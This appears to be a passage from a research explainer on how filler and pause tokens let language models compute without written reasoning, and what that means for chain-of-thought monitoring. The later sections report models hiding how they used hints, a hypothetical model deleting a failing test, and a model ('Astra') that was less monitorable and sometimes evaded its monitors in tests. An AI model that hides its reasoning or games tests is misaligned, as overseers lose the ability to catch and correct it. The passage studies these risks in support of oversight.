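DeepSeek V3's gain on two-fact addition is small. Brauer and colleagues report that counting filler corrected wrong answers on 135 of the 1,500 questions, or 9 per cent, but their significance test implies that roughly 80 right answers became wrong. That leaves a net gain of three or four percentage points.

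Accuracy generally rose with the amount of filler, then levelled off and eventually declined. As with Opus 4.5, filler before the question didn't help. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, which was trained to reason in words. With that reasoning switched off, its accuracy rose from 39 to 48 per cent on two-fact addition and from 31 to 46 per cent on systems of equations. But Qwen 3 480B, a comparably large model, improved only from 43 to 47 per cent on letter positions and didn't improve on addition.

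It isn't clear why filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's score on systems of equations but didn't help DeepSeek V3.2 with nested arithmetic. Both tasks require a series of calculations, but in a system of equations the model also has to find the right definitions among irrelevant ones. Extra positions may help more with that search than with the calculations.

### Which filler helps

Dots, counting numbers and the alphabet helped DeepSeek V3 about equally in one-fact addition, while scrambled numbers or letters left accuracy about 10 points lower. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the content of the filler doesn't matter as long as the sequence isn't disruptive.

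Baherwani and colleagues found more variation when they gave Qwen3-235B 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, Fibonacci numbers and the digits of pi. In one series of multiplication tests without worked examples, 13 of the 17 lowered accuracy. With two worked examples that contained the same filler, all 17 raised it, by an average of 3 points. Some of the fillers that lowered accuracy most without examples raised it most with them. Lanham and colleagues' null result might therefore be partly due to their prompt, though nobody has repeated their test on the same model with worked examples.

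Filler can also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to computation. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6 per cent of the multiplication problems without filler, but almost none after a list of animals, fruits or colours, when it produced very long outputs instead of short answers. The dots and Fibonacci numbers that didn't disturb its format raised accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points. A comparison between two kinds of filler may therefore show which one disrupts the model's output less, rather than which one helps it compute better.

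### What the model stores at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues first measured where DeepSeek V3 directs its attention. The position that produces the answer attends mostly to the instructions and worked examples. Without filler, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8 per cent, at layer 40 of 61. With filler, the question receives 3 to 4 per cent at that layer, while the filler receives 13 per cent when there are ten tokens and 18 per cent when there are a hundred. The filler positions attend to the question and to one another, which suggests that they collect information from the question and the answer position reads it from them.

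Attention shows only where information could flow, so they next used the logit lens to see what the filler positions contain. After each layer, they converted the vector at each filler position into word scores, as the model normally does only after its last layer. They then checked whether the highest-scoring number was one of the values the task requires.

In two-fact addition with ten dots, the first number appeared mostly at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

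The model may not use a value that the lens can read. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues transplanted parts of the KV cache from one question to another. For example, the original question might ask for the atomic number of silicon plus 62 (14 + 62 = 76), and the donor question for that of tungsten plus 62 (74 + 62 = 136). They ran both questions, replaced the keys and values at the original question's dots with those from the donor's, and let the model finish the original question. If the dots held nothing specific to the question, the swap would not make 136 more likely.

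In 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13 per cent of all pairs, and in 22 per cent of those where it had originally answered the donor question correctly and the other question wrongly. The dots' contents therefore influence the answer but usually don't determine it, which makes sense because the model can still attend to the original question when it answers.

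Transplants also worked for systems of equations, where the model has to calculate the intermediate value instead of recalling it. The donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35 per cent of cases, but to the donor's answer in only 6 per cent, so it disrupted the calculation more often than it replaced the result.

The most precise test used two-fact addition with pairs that differed in only one element. With 50 dots, the filler occupied 53 token positions, and the logit lens often found the first number at 12 of them. Transplanting only those 12 moved the donor's answer up 65 places, almost as far as the 70 places from transplanting all 53. Transplanting the other 41 moved it up only 12 places and never produced the donor's answer. This is strong evidence that the model uses the values the lens found, because those 12 positions had most of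 the effect.

### One pass spread over more positions

Solving the system of equations in the table requires a chain of results, 50 → 100 → 79 → 158 → 129. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to compare how DeepSeek V3 works through such chains in three conditions, with 500 examples per condition.

Without filler, the whole chain appears at the position that gives the answer, with early results in lower layers and later results in higher layers. With 25 dots, the results appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots. When the model writes out its reasoning, each result appears just before the place where the model writes it.

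Filler therefore seems to spread a single forward pass over more positions, rather than let the model reason step by step without writing the steps down. This agrees with the theory that padding adds width (parallel computation) but not depth (sequential computation), so filler shouldn't help with chains of reasoning that are too long for the model's layers.

Extra width can still help with a short chain. Without filler, the model has only a few positions after the question in which to calculate the answer. With dots, many positions can search for the right definitions at the same time, and the answer position can use the results of whichever searches succeeded. This is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the experiment doesn't test it. Brauer and colleagues also caution that their comparison is a visual summary of one task and doesn't prove that the model uses different algorithms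 with dots and with written steps.

### Recovering the values without knowing them

To draw these maps, the researchers had to know which values to look for. They also built a procedure that starts without them:

1. Run the model and save its vectors at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the upper half of the network and subtract each token's average score over all the examples, which removes tokens that are always prominent.
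3. Add up each token's scores over the layers and positions and keep the 50 highest.
4. Show the list to another language model, the judge, and ask what numbers or things the first model was thinking about.

One of the printed lists begins with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". Further down are "5", "Np" and "Californ". The question was evidently about neptunium (element 93) and boron (element 5). "Californ" is the start of californium, whose atomic number, 98, is the sum of the other two.

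The table shows how often the procedure recovered the right values, first by taking the top two tokens of the relevant type, then by using each of two Claude models as a judge. The judge's first two guesses had to include the right value or, in two-fact addition, both values.

| Task and model | Top two tokens | Haiku 4.5 as judge | Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
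| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

These rates cover only the questions that the model answered correctly. DeepSeek V3 answered about a quarter of the two-fact addition questions correctly, so the 82.3 per cent rate applies only to that quarter.

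To test whether the judge was guessing likely values without using the list, Brauer and colleagues gave it the list from a different question. Its accuracy fell to about 1 per cent. They used other controls to test which parts of the list it uses. When they kept only the numbers, Sonnet's score on two-fact addition for DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3 to 36.4 per cent, about the same as taking the top two numbers. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the score was 39.2 per cent.

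They interpret these controls as showing that the judge chooses among candidates in the list and doesn't generate its own. But in the second control, if 39.2 per cent is the share of cases in which the judge still named the original numbers, as it seems to be, the judge must have worked many of them out from the element names. Using them is legitimate, because the names also come from the model's vectors, but it makes the score depend on the judge's knowledge of chemistry. In the equations, where the variable names are nonsense and offer no such clues, the judge added almost nothing.

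The tasks were also easy to decode because each intermediate result was a number, an element or a city. The logit lens can reveal only what corresponds to words in the vocabulary, so it would be less useful for a vague plan or a probability distribution, and it would miss anything held in the attention pattern. The tests also didn't involve any model that was concealing its computation. The procedure requires access to a model's internal vectors, so outsiders can't apply it to the commercial models in which Greenblatt first found the effect.

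### When the filler can't read the question

The evidence from DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 may not apply to every model that improves with filler. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on multiplication without worked examples, and counting filler raised its accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent. When they used an attention mask to stop the filler from attending to anything before it, accuracy was still 60.7 per cent. The masked filler can't have computed anything about the numbers to be multiplied, because it had no access to them.

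A gain of 3.6 points in a single run could be chance, but in a second series of runs, with a lower baseline of 40 to 42 per cent, the filler added 5 to 9 points. Masking the filler left most of that gain intact.

*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require any computation at the filler. By its account, long meaningless sequences change the vectors of the meaningful tokens by an affine transformation, which means scaling them and adding a shift. Attention could produce such a change quite simply. Suppose a position's attention output is a without filler. If it now gives a share w of its attention to filler whose values average c, the output becomes

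(1 − w)a + wc.

This weakens the original signal and adds a constant, which may happen to put the later layers in a better state for the task. The paper's method, ARM, adjusts the vectors directly and improves reasoning scores without further training.

In another task, counting the variables in a piece of code, Qwen3-235B does seem to store relevant information at the filler tokens. Baherwani and colleagues trained linear probes to read the answer from the average vector over the filler. When the filler was animal names, which raised the model's accuracy a lot, the probe was right 70 per cent of the time at layer 75. When it was Fibonacci numbers, which hardly helped the model, the probe was right 55 per cent of the time, about the same as without filler.

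They also copied the vectors at the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. Copying at any layer up to 30 recovered more than 90 per cent of the difference in accuracy, and they conclude from this that the early layers establish the benefit. That doesn't quite follow, because copying at the very first layer is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals, so it should work wherever the benefit arises. The decline at higher layers is more informative. Recovery fell to 54 per cent at layer 50 and below zero at layer 70, which suggests that the answer position has received most of what it uses from the filler by then.

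Filler can therefore help in at least two ways, and one model may use both. For DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations, the transplants show that the contents of the dots matter, but not how much of the 30-point gain depends on those contents. Applying the same mask to that model and task would show how much of the gain requires the filler tokens to attend to the question.

### Is pretraining with pauses necessary?

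Goyal and colleagues' 2023 results suggested that a model had to encounter pauses in pretraining to benefit from them reliably. The newer results show this isn't a general rule, since several large models improve with filler after only a few worked examples. The companies don't publish all their training data, so some of these models may have trained on something similar. Even ordinary web text contains many counting sequences and rows of dots.

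Size alone doesn't explain what changed. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, far fewer than the 175 billion in the model that Lanham and colleagues tested. Qwen 3 480B is similar in size to DeepSeek V3 but hardly benefits from filler tokens. The newer models were also trained differently, and researchers tested them with different tasks and prompts. DeepSeek V3 gained nothing from full stops when Leviathan and colleagues told it to ignore them and tested it mostly on questions from standard benchmarks. They may also have used an earlier release.

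The older finding may still hold for models as small as Goyal and colleagues' and for ordinary tasks. The filler experiments use short arithmetic and factual puzzles that require a few hidden steps, so they don't show that a large model would answer reading-comprehension questions better after a row of dots. They also don't show that pretraining with pauses would be useless. A large model trained with pauses might benefit more than one trained without them, but nobody has compared the two.

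Training a large model to use filler after its original training has had limited success. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning on prompts with different kinds of filler, rewarding only the answers. On multiplication, the model soon came to favour filler made of the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits. Its answers improved, but the filler gave no advantage that lasted into testing. Supervised fine-tuning didn't produce a lasting advantage either. Rewarding the final answer may not be enough to teach a model what to compute at each filler token, just as training on answers alone was not enough for Pfau and colleagues' small transformer.

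## What the inserted tokens tell a reader

People often oversee language models by reading what the models write before answering. Such a reader would learn little from most of the tokens in the earlier sections. A pause has no content, a planning token gives a cluster number, and an abstract token is a letter with no translation. Only Quiet-STaR's thoughts are in words, and training rewarded them for predicting text rather than describing what the model was doing. The methods also differ in how much unwritten reasoning they allow. Fixed pauses add almost no step-by-step reasoning, while private vocabularies and internal states that the model feeds back to itself can add a lot.

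### Faithfulness and monitorability

Written reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable if an overseer can use it to find out a specific fact about the model's behaviour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define monitorability relative to a condition, such as "the response contains a deliberate error". The reasoning is monitorable for that condition if someone with the prompt and the reasoning can work out whether the response meets it.

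Either property can exist without the other. Suppose a model repairs a program, justifies the repair with an argument it didn't use, and mentions that it will delete a failing test. The justification is unfaithful, but an overseer can still catch the deletion. Conversely, if a model's answer depends on the abstract tokens of Ramji and colleagues, those tokens are part of the computation, but nobody can read them.

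Unfaithful reasoning is common. *Reading Between the Dots* cites experiments in which Chen and colleagues planted hints in prompts. In many settings, reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, regard faithfulness tests as only a proxy for monitorability. They object that most of these tests use simple questions and can't separate reasoning a model has to write down from reasoning it merely tends to write down. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI test monitorability directly in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In one kind of test, they change the prompt and check whether a monitor that reads the reasoning can tell. In the others, the monitor has to identify the steps that led to a correct answer or predict a property of the response.

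*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that is easier to run: a language model grades the reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning one would expect). A row of pause tokens would fail both tests.

### What a reader learns from each kind of token

A pause token that the experimenter inserts is the same symbol in the same place whatever the model computes. An overseer could predict it without running the model, so they learn nothing about the computation from reading it.

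A pause that the model chooses can mark where it was unsure. In *Catch Your Breath*, pauses follow every word, so an overseer would have to look up the probability of "don't know" instead. Even then, the signal is hard to interpret, because the model may be unsure of its wording but sure of its facts. An overseer can also measure uncertainty about the next word without pauses, from the probabilities an ordinary model gives to each candidate.

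Planning tokens reveal a little more, because the model picks one of several labels. With K-means or SQ-VAE, however, the labels are only numbered clusters. To find out what cluster 3 means, someone has to read many steps with that label and look for what they share, which may not match any category a person would use. Labels based on arithmetic operators are readable from the start, but they lowered the largest model's mathematics scores. A label also adds little information, since the step that follows it is in words.

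Abstract tokens replace the words of a solution. In one of Ramji and colleagues' illustrations, a car drives from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, and the whole trip takes four hours. The ordinary solution sets up the equation d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4, where d is the distance from A to B, and solves it in eight steps. The abstract version has 13 tokens, beginning C, AE, F, A, BB, followed by the same answer, 120 km. A reader can check the answer but can't tell whether the model set up an equation, tried out distances or made two mistakes that cancelled out.

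Quiet-STaR's thoughts look much easier to read. Zelikman and colleagues did nothing to keep them understandable, but expected them to be at least partly so because they come from a model trained on human language. In the magnesium example, the thought begins "1 --, so the equation of the reaction" and breaks off partway through that equation. The partial equation is wrong, because it has one magnesium atom where magnesium nitride requires three. Training put little pressure on the model to correct the mistake, because naming the ingredients is probably enough to make "heating the metal" more likely as the next phrase. A reader can tell what the model was about to discuss, but shouldn't take the equation as the model's best attempt at the chemistry.

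Other thoughts are rough drafts of the next few words, such as "the more difficult" just before "trickiest for students". They give no reason to expect those words.

Zelikman and colleagues say in their ethics statement that it is impossible to know whether the reasoning a model puts into words accurately represents its internal processing. They also say that nothing stops the model from using harmful or biased reasoning if it helps prediction, and that it is unclear what the thoughts should be used for. The mixing head's weight shows how far each prediction relied on the thought, and an experimenter could replace the thought and see whether the prediction changes. These tests can show that a thought had an effect, but not that the model used the thought's words in their ordinary sense or that it did no other relevant reasoning.

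### Why long reasoning has to appear in the text

Korbak and about 40 other researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argue that some reasoning has to pass through the tokens a model writes. Within one pass through a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. It can return to the lower layers only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. A chain of steps longer than the stack of layers must therefore use written tokens as working memory.

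The architectural part of the argument shows only that some information must be in the tokens. To conclude that people can understand that information, Korbak and colleagues need a second premise, which is that pretraining teaches models to use words much as people do. They expect this to hold by default but acknowledge that further training could weaken it.

Both premises still hold for models with fixed pauses, because a pause carries no result from the top of the network to the bottom. With abstract tokens, the first premise holds because the model still has to write down its intermediate results, but the second fails because the symbols have no human meaning. Both premises fail for methods such as Coconut (2024), which feed the model's last internal vector straight back in as the next input, so the chain no longer passes through written tokens.

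Quiet-STaR also leaves the first premise intact. Its effect on the second is harder to judge, because its thoughts start out as ordinary language but aren't rewarded for staying that way.

Even where both premises hold, the argument covers only tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its tendency to do so. On an easy task, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and different training could remove that tendency. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models learn to do more of it internally.

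Fixed filler can help a model solve more problems without written steps. DeepSeek V3 solved about twice as many systems of equations with filler as without it, while writing no steps. The chains of reasoning were short enough to fit within the model's layers, so the result is compatible with the claim about long ones. But a reader who assumed that a correct answer to such a problem required written work would have been wrong more often with the filler than without it.

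### Measuring unwritten reasoning

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind quantified the argument with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations between one readable point in the computation and the next, where each operation combines at most two numbers. For example, in a small network with one input, two layers of four units and one output, the first layer multiplies and applies its activation function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies, adds four products in two rounds and applies its function, which takes four steps. The output takes three more, so the depth is 9.

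For Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, they calculate an upper bound of

4,370 + 8 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At 1,000 tokens this comes to about 4,450. Fifty pauses would add 0.6 to it, and a pause after every token would add 8. These additions are tiny because only 4 of the model's 26 layers attend to the whole text, and a sum over twice as many positions takes just one more round.

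Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points are readable. Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, propose a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. A token counts as readable if the model learned to produce it from human-readable material and the developers haven't turned it into a code for some other kind of data. New symbols don't count unless people have given each one an understandable meaning, such as marking the end of a text. A token also doesn't count if gradients flow back through it from later steps.

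Applied to the methods discussed here, the rule gives these approximate depths, as multiples of one pass through the model:

| Method | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Fixed pauses or filler | 1 |
| Quiet-STaR thoughts | 1, since each token of a thought is a readable point |
| All layers run twice (a looped transformer) | 2 |
| 128 abstract tokens | About 128 |
| 1,000 internal vectors fed back as input | 1,000 |

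Sheffield and colleagues find that no open-weight model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000, and that the maximum has grown slowly over the years. They estimate that doubling a model's depth by looping would equal years of growth at the usual pace.

Counting steps alone can overstate how much hidden reasoning planning tokens allow. Operator labels would probably satisfy the rule, because people assigned their meanings, but cluster labels would not. Each label can attend to the earlier ones, so five single-token cluster labels form a chain of about six passes that bypasses the words. But the labels carry so little information that they leave hardly any room for hidden reasoning.

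Sheffield and colleagues discuss an alternative definition that would count any narrow enough channel as a readable point. It would give sensible results for planning tokens, but it would also rate abstract tokens as no more opaque than words, which they consider a drawback. But they suspect that feeding back whole vectors may become worthwhile with less training than abstract tokens would need. A definition that failed to count abstract tokens as opaque might therefore still identify the more pressing case, whole vectors.

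Their measure is also designed to ignore changes in the text. A model's written reasoning could become garbled during training without any change in depth. Stepwise internalisation trains a model to do its written steps within a single pass, and Fast Quiet-STaR trains a model that needs no thoughts at inference. Both leave the reader with no reasoning text, but the depth remains one pass. The measure also misses the gain that DeepSeek V3 gets from filler, because that gain comes from width.

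Measuring what a model can do when it writes no reasoning would be more direct. Sheffield and colleagues also favour this, but point out that the result depends on how fully the model uses its abilities and how much practice the testers give it. The measurement also requires a finished model, whereas developers can use depth to help decide whether to train one.

The absolute numbers depend on what counts as one operation. Sheffield and colleagues allow more to happen in a single step, so they count 1,922 steps for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' total. They therefore recommend that developers of secret models report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way.

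The decision about what is readable can matter far more. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates a bound on the depth of a Google model that writes a block of text by repeatedly revising all of it, passing vectors as well as draft tokens from one revision to the next. For the same architecture, the bound is 608,016 (28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model) if those intermediate states count as unreadable, and 23,571 (1.1 times) if they count as readable.

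### Can internal states replace readable text?

Sheffield and colleagues think large amounts of unwritten serial reasoning are a reason to be cautious about such designs. Many of the actions that worry them most would require a model to make a plan and revise it over many steps. If the model can do this only in words, an overseer has a chance to read the plan. They don't expect tools for reading internal states to replace written reasoning soon. They also predict that these tools will work less well on models with deep unwritten reasoning, because that reasoning may use concepts people don't have.

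One of their co-authors is Ryan Greenblatt, who found the filler effect in commercial models. The filler itself is of little concern by their measure, but they worry mainly about designs that pass unreadable results from one step to the next.

By contrast, *Reading Between the Dots* argues that a token that means nothing to a reader can still hold a decodable value inside the network, which an auditor with access to the model's vectors can look for. On this view, monitorability depends on the model's whole computation, not only its words. Results from decoding filler positions support this for simple arithmetic and factual puzzles. Sheffield and colleagues mention that the DiffusionGemma researchers could often understand what that model's intermediate vectors encoded, but doubt that such methods can fully substitute for written reasoning.

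The filler results don't settle the disagreement, because they come from the easier case of a single pass whose intermediate results correspond to words. A long chain of abstract tokens could be much harder to decode. So far, the evidence that internal states can be read is strongest in settings where the model can do the least unwritten serial reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues' prediction about larger models hasn't been tested.

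Decoding also requires access to the model's internal vectors, whereas anyone can use readable text unless the developer hides it.

### What developers report

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease "substantial".

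OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in adversarial tests, and the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning. This looks more like a decline in what Korbak and colleagues call the propensity to think out loud than in the necessity to do so. If so, the serial argument still offers some protection on harder tasks.

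OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If those flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI says preserving monitorability is a core research goal, but that the results show the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

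The cause of the decline is unclear. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, describes reports that part of Astra is a looped transformer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Others were more worried about competitors taking the technique further than about Astra itself.

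Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). He expects monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors if those models were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. They think greater depth could have contributed significantly to the fall in monitorability, although the public evidence doesn't establish that it did.

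The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka is less alarmed by looping because it adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and doesn't stop the model from writing out its reasoning. A model that loops more may need to write fewer steps, but the same may be true of a larger model. His point usefully corrects Kahn's description of the final answer as a looped model's only readable output. Astra still writes a chain of thought, which is why OpenAI could measure its monitorability.

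Looping adds depth to a model's computation, whereas pausing adds width. No developer appears to have said publicly that a released model uses pause tokens. This is only weak evidence that none does, because companies disclose little about how they train their models, and their software could remove any pauses before users see the text.
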